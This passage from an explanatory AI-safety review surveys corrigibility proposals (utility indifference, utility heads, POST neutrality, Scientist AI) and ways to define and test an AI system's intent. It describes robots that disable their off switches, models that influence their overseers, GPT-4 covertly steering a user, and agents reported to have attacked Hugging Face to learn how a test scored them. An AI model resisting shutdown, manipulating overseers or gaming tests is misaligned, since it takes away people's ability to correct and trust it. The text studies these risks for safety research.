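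But the robot has no reason to keep the switch working either. Suppose a wire in the switch is loose and tightening it would lower the robot's total by 0.01. The robot expects a total of 1 whether or not the switch works, so a repair would only reduce that to 0.99. It would also take a bumpy shortcut that might shake the wire loose, if the shortcut saved any time at all. The robot meets the first part of Soares and colleagues' definition but fails the part about repairs. They examined corrections of this type and found none that met all their requirements.

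Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) points out a related weakness. An indifferent agent doesn't prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction, so it may create subagents (other programs that do part of its work) that ignore such instructions. The paper proves that utility indifference can keep an agent responsive to shutdown and benefit the user, but the proof relies on demanding conditions. For example, whatever the agent did earlier, it must still be able to obey, and even when it plans as if no shutdown will come, its behaviour must leave the human able to tell when one is needed. These conditions assume much of what designers hoped utility indifference would provide.

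The size of the payment matters too. Suppose the robot has to come to a control desk to be switched off, and the detour makes the parcel so late that delivering it would be worth only 0.8 instead of 1. If the payment equals what the robot expects once it is at the desk, it gets 0.8 for coming and 1 for ignoring the call. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* suggests paying what the robot would have expected if it had avoided the shutdown, which is 1 here.

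These results are for an agent that calculates expected values and acts on them. A wrong estimate does little harm if the planner and the compensating reward both use it, but engineers might set the reward with a separately trained critic whose estimates differ from the planner's. If the planner values a delivery at 1 and the critic puts it below 2/3, disabling the switch becomes the better option again. If the critic puts it at 1.1, the robot expects 1.03 from leaving the switch alone and 1.1 from pressing it, so it has a reason to switch itself off. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls this balance nearly impossible to achieve. A trained policy may not calculate expected values at all. The compensating reward would then affect it only through training, which can tie a policy only loosely to its reward, as happened with the CoinRun agent.

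*Absolutist AI* proposes duties instead. The agent may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. This needs no balancing, but the paper concedes that the agent would be motivated to find loopholes in its duties.

Holtman responds with a safety layer that designers could add to any agent that maximises a utility function. He proves, for a model that he also simulated, that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile environments and that the agent acquires an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. So an agent can be corrigible without being indifferent to its safety mechanism. However, the proof applies only to an ideal maximiser, and Holtman notes that a hostile environment may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

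### Nayebi's utility heads: ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that putting everything into one reward is a mistake. He considers environments where an agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause catastrophes that the reward fails to penalise. He claims that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in all of these environments if the agent simply maximises its expected total reward.

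His alternative scores each step with five separate functions, which he calls utility heads:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access falls below 0 if the agent changes the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below 0 if the action changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
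5. Task utility measures the usefulness of the result, between −$B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises the weighted sum

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

where the weights are far enough apart that the lower heads can't outvote the higher ones in the ways that matter. For example, let $B$ be 1, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and suppose that any irreversible action reduces the fourth score by at least 0.5. These numbers satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the robot acts without approval, it loses 20 points on deference. Even if doing so turned a lie into the truth (12 points), avoided the largest possible side effect (5) and turned the worst delivery into the best (2), it would gain only 19. The switch head can't make up the difference, because acting without approval in this game means disabling the switch.

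Nayebi's first theorem covers a single decision. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch as it is, tells the truth, and avoids irreversible effects. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible.

The theorem describes a very deferential robot, which has to ask permission ten times on its way down the corridor if each move counts as an action. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. The proof of net benefit assumes an overseer who always refuses when acting would be worse than stopping, and someone who approves requests without reading them doesn't meet that assumption.

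Another problem is that the switch head penalises repairs, because its formula penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. In the loose wire example, the robot could lose up to 7 points by tightening the wire, so it would have a much stronger motive to leave the wire alone than under utility indifference. Designers could presumably correct this by penalising only reductions in that chance.

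#### What happens when the heads are learned

Unlike Armstrong's proposal, this one comes with a theorem for learned heads. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines the error in the learned score with the planner's shortfall from the best plan, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, $C$ is 3.2, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probability is at most 3.2%.

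Nayebi's abstract describes heads learned to a certain mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. Engineers can estimate the average error by testing, but the largest error may occur in a situation that nobody has tested. A planner also tends to find such situations, as Tian and colleagues' experiments with world models showed.

The extension to many steps is much weaker than it looks. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and each of three safety margins has to be larger than

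$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5)$$

so that no later gain can make up for breaking a rule now. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is always more than four times $\alpha_4$. Both can hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, which requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/9. A delivery ten moves away would then count for less than a billionth of its value. The bound on the failure probability also includes a factor that grows with every step, and with $\gamma$ below 1/9 it exceeds 400 million after ten steps. Hardly any learned system could be accurate enough for such a bound to mean anything.

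The design may still work better than the theorem can show. Nayebi suggests ways to build each head for a language model. For example, the truthfulness head could check factual claims against retrieved documents. Engineers could also test each head separately. The guarantee is useful for single decisions with a known worst-case error, but not for an agent that has to plan a delivery.

### POST: no preference about how long to run

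Thornley, whose shutdown theorem came up earlier, proposes changing the agent's preferences. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run. The robot prefers a one-hour run with three deliveries to a one-hour run with two, but has no preference between either of them and a two-hour run.

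Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths, much as if it were certain that it couldn't change them. Suppose the delivery robot is such an agent. In runs that last long enough for the delivery, leaving the switch alone is worth 1 and interfering is worth 0.9. In runs that end early, the values are 0 and −0.1. Leaving the switch alone is better by 0.1 in both cases, so the robot prefers it whatever the probabilities are, and nobody has to calculate a compensating reward.

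A forum post on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* says the resulting agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between runs of different lengths. By the same logic, the robot wouldn't accept a loss of 0.01 to tighten the loose wire, since a working switch only makes shorter runs more likely. The proposal therefore seems to share this gap with utility indifference.

#### Training for neutrality

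In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to have such preferences. The agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the run. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* had already tried the method on simpler agents.

In training, the agent repeats each grid many times, and its reward is reduced when it keeps choosing the same length. With a reduction factor of 0.8, an agent that has chosen three short runs and no long ones would get about half as much reward (0.8³) for another short run as for an equally good long one. The agent does best by choosing between the lengths at random and collecting as many coins as it can in each.

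The researchers scored neutrality with the entropy

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

where $P(l)$ is the probability of a run of length $l$. With two possible lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects, compared with the best it could expect in a run of that length.

On grids not used in training, the neutral agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from overfitting.

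They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written choices between coins. On 1,000 new questions, a normally trained version always chose the long run with more coins. The neutral version chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times.

The test closest to real shutdown resistance gave a less convincing result. The models could either influence a human overseer, which raised their expected reward but reduced oversight, or keep the oversight and get a higher reward for any given length. The normally trained model influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 cases, and the neutral one in 47%. Although that is a large drop, an agent with Neutrality+ should never influence the overseer, and 47% is roughly what a model would produce if it had learned to choose at random. Cullen and colleagues leave direct tests of Neutrality+ to future work.

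#### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses the delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 on average, yet it receives the highest possible score for usefulness because the measure compares its results only with those from other runs of the same length. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring how his choice affects his chance of going to jail.

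Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They cite Thornley's argument that agents with Neutrality+ can be useful in the everyday sense too, and they plan to test it. The argument is plausible when other people decide how long a robot runs, because the robot can still plan well for each possible length, but it is less plausible when the best way to help is to stay on longer.

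It is unclear whether training can instil POST more reliably than it can instil good goals. Thornley expects that it can, because the condition is simple and the length of a run is easy to observe, so training can reward the agent accurately. That is a fair reason to expect fewer errors, but the CoinRun designers could also observe the coin accurately, and their agent still learned the wrong goal. The theorem holds for an agent whose preferences satisfy its conditions exactly, while the experiments show that small trained systems partly satisfy them in toy settings.

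### Scientist AI: a predictor without a goal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a different route, which he and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. He launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

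Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that current training gives language models goals in two ways. It teaches them to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then rewards them for answers that people approve of. The proposed system avoids the first of these by labelling its data. A sentence from a website enters the data as "this author claimed X", while "X is true" is a separate statement whose probability the system estimates. A story about a robot that begs for its life is then evidence about what people write, and the system has no reason to talk like the robot.

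A rule called consequence invariance avoids the second problem by requiring that training never select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose engineers tried several versions of a predictor in a building and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true. A version that announced "the lobby will be empty" and so kept people away would look very accurate. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection and train the predictor only on a fixed set of data, where influencing people cannot improve its score.

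The predictor can then serve as a guardrail for another system. Suppose the delivery planner proposes a route through the lobby, and the predictor estimates a 2% chance of injuring someone, against 0.1% if the robot stays where it is. The odds of harm rise about twentyfold, from 1:999 to 1:49. The guardrail blocks the route if the natural logarithm of this increase, about 3, exceeds a threshold.

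#### The safety bound

Even with no reward for manipulation, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share.

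They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. As a rough illustration, suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor wrongly approves 40 separate steps, and an arbitrary predictor has an even chance of approving each one. The share is then 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a billion.

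But the errors of a trained network are often related. In Tian and colleagues' world model, a single fault in the training data repeatedly made the model misjudge movements in the same direction. If one learned bias makes the predictor underestimate a whole class of harms, all 40 approvals could occur together, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be very large. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because training has no signal that favours harmful patterns, but their bound assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and whether that limit holds for a real network is an empirical question.

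Unlike the guarantees for utility indifference and POST, this one covers predictors that are only partly trained. But it measures danger against the best estimate that the data and the system's prior assumptions support, not against the truth. If the data contain too little about a hazard, a predictor can match that estimate perfectly and still miss the hazard. There is also no finished algorithm for the labelling step, only a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words, although they argue that using these to cause harm would again take coordinated errors.

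When LawZero released *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) in July, it had published no experimental test of the paper's safety case. The paper describes the case as a formal one that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

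#### A predictor in a loop

The main objection is that a predictor can easily become part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to get a parcel to room 12, carry out that action, feed the result back to the predictor and repeat. The predictor has no goal, but the combined system finds another route when a door is locked, which is the usual sign of a goal.

Bengio and colleagues agree that their guarantee doesn't rule this out. They say any agency should come from separate code that people can read and audit, and the predictor should check actions before the system takes them. They claim safety only against goals that arise inside the predictor, and explicitly make no claim about the safety of agents built around it. LawZero says it is now working on such agents.

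This is an improvement over a goal hidden in a network's weights, because an auditor can read the loop's goal. But it doesn't remove the incentive to resist shutdown. An honest predictor would show that disabling the switch raises the chance of delivery from 0.7 to 1, and a loop that picks the most promising action would disable it. To prevent this, the designers have to include interference with the switch among the harms the guardrail checks for, or give the loop a corrigible goal.

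A loop also places greater demands on the guardrail. The safety case doesn't cover harm from unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes. A planner that searches thousands of actions could exploit these mistakes, even if they were scattered at random, just as it exploits errors in a world model.

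## What would show that a system intended an outcome?

Suppose the delivery robot takes a bumpy shortcut, a loose wire shakes free, and its off switch stops working. If the robot took the shortcut to save energy, engineers can prevent a repeat by fastening the wire, but if it did so to break the switch, it will probably look for another way to break it. The route and the damage are the same in both cases, so the engineers have to find out why the robot chose that route.

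### Why an "intention" field is not enough

If the robot runs a BDI program, engineers can look up its current intentions and may find the entry "deliver to room 12 by the shortcut". Even if that label matches the plan's steps, the entry identifies only the plan, not which of its several effects led the program to choose it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as basic instead of defining it, and that they combine poorly with systems that learn from data. Cohen and Levesque did define intention. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, summarise their definition as roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring the outcome about. They point out that Cohen and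 Levesque's logic can't express how much an agent values an outcome, or what it would have done in other circumstances. The engineers need the latter, because they want to find out whether the robot would have taken the shortcut if the switch had not been at stake.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reports that Lagioia and Sartor concluded in 2020 that an AI programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) can have the mental element of a crime. That is reasonable if the BDI entries control what the agent does. Checking whether they do requires changing something and watching the agent, and the same kind of check works on systems that have no such entries.

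### What courts ask

Ashton bases his definitions on criminal law, partly so that a developer's idea of intention might match a court's. Some acts are offences only if the person had a certain intention. One example is "spoofing" in financial markets, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, to mislead other traders. Showing that a trading algorithm was spoofing therefore requires a way to establish what it intended.

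Someone directly intends a result if their purpose is to cause it, even if they don't enjoy it or it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Someone also intends the steps necessary to achieve their purpose. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt an official.

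Oblique intent covers side effects that a person foresees as virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an insured plane to collect the payout. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths but knows that they are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. English courts can treat this as intention, even in a murder case. The American Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted, calls it acting "knowingly" and ranks it just below acting "purposely". Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, ranks lower still.

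This would mean that the delivery robot obliquely intended to break the switch if it took the shortcut to save energy while predicting that the switch would almost certainly break. If it had predicted only a 2% chance of that, the most anyone could allege would be recklessness. If its world model had no variable for the switch, it couldn't have intended the damage, and the question would be whether its designers were negligent.

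#### Ashton's requirements

According to Ashton, an agent can intend something only if, among other things, it chooses actions that affect its surroundings, predicts their results with its own causal model, has plans, and prefers some states of the world to others. An agent that tries random actions early in training hardly intends their results.

He then gives twelve requirements for the definition itself. The agent must be aware, or at least potentially aware, of the result and free to act otherwise. It must also act, since someone who only plans to buy a lottery ticket doesn't yet intend to win. Its action must cause the result in a way that it foresaw. To intend a future result through future actions, it must also be committed to those actions. A low chance of success doesn't rule out intent, and neither does failure. Necessary means count as directly intended, and almost certain side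 effects as obliquely intended. Finally, intent must be judged by the agent's own beliefs when it acted, so a man who plants a fake bomb that the police sold him as real has the same intention as one whose bomb works.

The requirement about beliefs is easier to check in a planner than in a person, because engineers can look up what the planner predicted. But Ashton notes that some reinforcement-learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. The CoinRun agent's policy, for example, maps an image to a move, so there may be no prediction to look up.

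Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions: the agent had alternatives, it could observe or infer the result, it foresaw that its action could cause the result, and it aimed at the result. The last condition is too loose, because a result also counts as an aim if some alternative action was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when they can't observe what the accused was thinking. Read literally, though, the condition means that a robot directly intends to hit someone if it crosses the lobby, where the risk of a collision is 2%, instead of taking the corridor, where the risk is 0.1%.

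### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

A stricter approach is to consider what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and they define intention in two steps.

The first step is to identify the variables that the agent intended to affect. The test compares the agent's chosen action with an alternative, supposing that the alternative would leave some variable at the value it would have had under the chosen action. If the alternative would then be at least as good as the chosen action, the agent intended to affect that variable. If several variables have to be held at those values together, the agent intended to affect all of them, provided that no smaller group would be enough.

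The result depends on which alternatives the robot's choice is compared with. Suppose a delivery is worth 20 points and the penalties for the two routes are as before, 5 for the lobby and 6.05 for the corridor. Crossing the lobby is then worth 15, taking the corridor 13.95, and staying in the mailroom 0. If the parcel would reach room 12 anyway, staying would be worth 20, which is more than crossing the lobby. Compared with staying, therefore, the robot crossed the lobby to deliver the parcel. Guaranteeing the parcel's arrival wouldn't make the corridor more valuable, because the parcel arrives by that route too. But cutting the corridor's travel time to the lobby's 4 minutes would raise its value to 15.95, which is also more than 15. Compared with taking the corridor, the robot chose the lobby to save time. Both answers are right, because the first explains why the robot left the mailroom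 and the second explains why it took the lobby. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the set of alternatives open for this reason, and suggest including the default action or what society would regard as the moral one.

The choice of variables also affects what a person counts as intending. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley towards a man on a side track, and hitting him stops it before it kills five other people. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, they intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Two investigators could therefore agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about the intention.

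The second step identifies the intended value of each variable, which is the best value the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, and the best outcome the surgeon considered possible was a cure, so the surgeon did not intend the death.

Ward and colleagues show two faults in this second step with the example of a recommender algorithm that tries to maximise how long a user watches. It can show her something that suits her taste or something addictive, and she will watch either. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Under the definition, the algorithm intends the viewing while she sleeps, even though its choice doesn't affect whether she falls asleep. The definition also implies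 that the algorithm doesn't intend her ordinary viewing, because a better outcome was possible, even though that viewing is the reason for its choice.

### Would it have acted the same if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward and colleagues keep the first step and apply it to particular outcomes. Their basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome.

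In their arson example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would rather keep the garage, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The means to a goal also pass this test. A robot that has to fetch coffee gets beans, operates the espresso machine, and resists being switched off. If someone guaranteed the result of any one of these steps, the robot could skip that step and do just as well. It therefore intends each of these results, including staying switched on.

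#### The inequality

The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$. The agent intentionally caused the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and $Y$ and $W$ contain nothing superfluous. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if, in a set of circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ turn out as they would have under $\pi$.

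We can use this to compare two delivery robots that both take the bumpy shortcut. A delivery is worth 1, and on the smooth route there is a 0.3 chance that someone switches the robot off before it arrives. The shortcut always breaks the switch. It also saves energy worth 0.05 and wears the tyres, which subtracts 0.01. The first robot gets nothing if someone switches it off. The second has Armstrong's correction, so a shutdown pays it as much as a delivery. The shortcut is worth 1 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 1.04 to both. The smooth route is worth the following:

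| Guaranteed on the smooth route | Ordinary robot | Robot with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A broken switch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The energy saving | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Both | 1.05 | 1.05 |

For the robot with the correction, guaranteeing the energy saving is enough to make the smooth route at least as good as the shortcut, so it intended only to save energy, and breaking the switch was a side effect. For the ordinary robot, the smooth route is at least as good only if the energy saving and the broken switch are both guaranteed, so it intended both.

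Without the minimality condition, one could add the broken switch to the second robot's energy saving, and the inequality would still hold, implying that this robot also intended to break the switch. But the condition can also exclude too much. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies because she wants good grades and the job they will bring. Because guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, the definition counts only the grades as intended, although she clearly wants the job too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates having good grades from enjoying them. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition needs the same kind of fix.

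Ward and colleagues deal with the sleeping user by applying minimality to the circumstances $W$ as well. The algorithm's choice makes no difference when she is asleep, so $W$ excludes those occasions, and the algorithm doesn't intentionally cause her to "watch" then. But the ordinary robot's breaking the switch also made no difference on days when nobody would have pressed it. Taken literally, the definition has the odd implication that the robot did not intentionally break the switch on those days, although it had no way of knowing which kind of day it was. This is hard to reconcile with Ashton's requirement to judge an agent by what it believed when it acted.

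#### A path from decision to utility

A simpler check uses only a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects in which some nodes are decisions and some are utilities. An agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Bob's diagram has a path from the fire to the insurance money to his utility. An arrow also leads from the fire to Alice's car, but no arrow leads from the car, so Bob cannot have intended the fire's effect on it.

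Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains this path. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome. The actual numbers may be different, so the diagram can rule out an intention but can't confirm one. For example, the robot that leaves wet tracks in the lobby can't have intended them if nothing it values depends on the carpet. If the office manager starts switching the robot off whenever the carpet is wet, a path appears, and engineers have to look at the numbers to tell whether it intends the tracks.

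The same diagram test identifies what Everitt and colleagues in 2021 called instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive if controlling a variable would affect how well it can do, whereas intention is about why the agent chose its policy. Because the test applies to both, designers can use a diagram to look for unwanted instrumental goals before building the system.

#### Where this differs from the law

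Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so by their definition the man with the bomb did not intend to kill anyone. He intended the explosion, because he needed it to get the insurance money, but he would still have brought the bomb if the passengers' deaths had been guaranteed without it.

Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds oblique intent to two earlier definitions of this type, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. His version doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. It also covers the case of a bomb that has only a 10% chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely when the man plants the bomb, but Ashton counts them as obliquely intended because they are almost certain if the plan succeeds.

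Which definition is better depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding whether fastening the wire will solve the problem needs to know whether the robot directly intended to break the switch, because only then will it look for another way to break it. A court deciding who is responsible for the damage may not care about that difference.

### Testing behaviour

Checking the inequality requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, which engineers can read from a planner but not from most trained networks. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. Observers guarantee the outcome in the real environment and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have made it do so, they conclude that the agent intended the outcome.

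To test the two robots, engineers could recharge the battery after each smooth trip by the amount that the shortcut would have saved. The robot with the correction would switch to the smooth route, now worth 1.05 instead of 1.00, and the ordinary robot would keep using the shortcut. The engineers would not need to know either robot's formula, but both robots would need information about the recharging.

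Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it maximises expected utility under every possible intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so. The theorem does not cover other agents, and robust optimality is hard to achieve. The planners in Tian and colleagues' experiments, for example, often ended with a worse plan than one they had already found.

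An agent that is not optimal may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to what it wants. Suppose engineers wet the lobby carpet in advance to test whether the robot wants it wet, and the robot takes the corridor because its wheels slip on wet carpet. A careless tester would conclude from this change that the robot had earlier crossed the lobby to wet the carpet.

#### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural test to the CoinRun experiments. The original agent ran to the end of the level even with the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every smaller set of outcomes, as the definition requires, is infeasible. Putting a coin within reach also only approximates guaranteeing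 that the agent will get it.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

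In another test, GPT-4's instructions were to make the user say "banana". When asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long, yellow fruit. When the user then suggested a banana, it agreed. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model without this goal might also have agreed. GPT-4's response when the user suggested an apple is more informative, because it called the apple a good choice but kept hinting at the yellow fruit. In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", as expected if "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

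In the last case, the test gave a result that hardly anyone would accept at face value. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make" the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

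Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They accept that the teaching may have been intentional if the second explanation is right. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, because naming the explosive also affected GPT-4's response. A control prompt could test this by having the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, the guarantee would not explain the refusal.

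These demonstrations don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was close enough to robustly optimal for their theorem to apply approximately, because it adapted well to many kinds of task. But the theorem covers only exact optimality, and they acknowledge it is unclear how well that assumption fits language models.

### Later tests and a current case

The behavioural test resembles a control in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, where the models had already submitted their answers. Like the sentence about the explosive, this control did more than guarantee an outcome, because it also removed any confusion about the instructions. Biyani and colleagues instead cancelled tasks, which made finishing them worthless. An agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task should allow shutdown in both situations, so a test that used both would be stronger.

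With language models, testers also have to decide what counts as a change in behaviour. "I'll cross the lobby" and "Taking the lobby route" describe the same action in different words. Ward and colleagues assumed that a change in the answer's meaning was a change in policy. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that comparing individual tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, is often inadequate for such agents. They propose comparing high-level features of the actions instead, and tried this on text-based games and generated text.

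There can also be too little evidence to decide either way. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for judging after the fact whether an agent acted intentionally. The method computes how much agency the agent had and an "intention quotient" for its policy. If agency is too low, or the quotient lies between a lower and an upper threshold, the result is "not enough evidence." Investigators then generate similar scenarios and judge all the results together. For the robot, these might be trips on which the shortcut saves less energy or the wire is tighter. This makes it less likely that a single odd response will be judged intentional.

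Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how a test scored them, rather than by stealing its answers. Their evidence was over 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts with written reasoning. In the transcripts, many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible. The researchers' caution was justified because they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the material, lacked a small part of it, and could not query the main model to test the motive.

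### What an attribution needs

Anyone who claims that the delivery robot took the shortcut in order to break its switch should be able to supply four things:

- **Alternatives.** They should name the routes that the robot could have taken instead and say which one they are comparing with the shortcut. If the smooth route was closed that day, the choice of the shortcut is no evidence of a motive.
- **Beliefs.** They should show that the robot expected the shortcut to break the switch. For a planner, the logged predictions can show this. For a language model, the written reasoning is evidence, but it may not reflect how the model chose.
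- **Interventions.** They should report what the robot did when they guaranteed the energy saving, the broken switch, or both, and include a control for anything else that the guarantee might have changed.
- **A level of confidence.** They should say how many trials they ran and which other explanations remain. If the robot took the smooth route in all of 20 trials with the energy saving guaranteed, it could still prefer the shortcut up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

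## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Engineers can learn why the delivery robot took a shortcut by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the robot changes its route. They may also want to know how strongly its behaviour as a whole is directed at an outcome, for example to detect when a system designed without goals has begun to pursue one. Several researchers have tried to measure this with a number that can be calculated without looking inside the system. Many start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict what it does.

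### Agents, devices and adaptation

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. To describe it as a device, an observer lists which output follows from each input. To describe it as an agent, the observer names a function that the system optimises and works out its behaviour from that. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the robot is heading for room 12 and takes the correct turning 90% of the time, and a 99% chance that it turns at random. If the next ten turnings all lead towards room 12, the probability that the robot is heading there rises to about 78%. But a robot replaying a recorded route would also make these ten turnings. The probability therefore depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how plausible each seemed beforehand.

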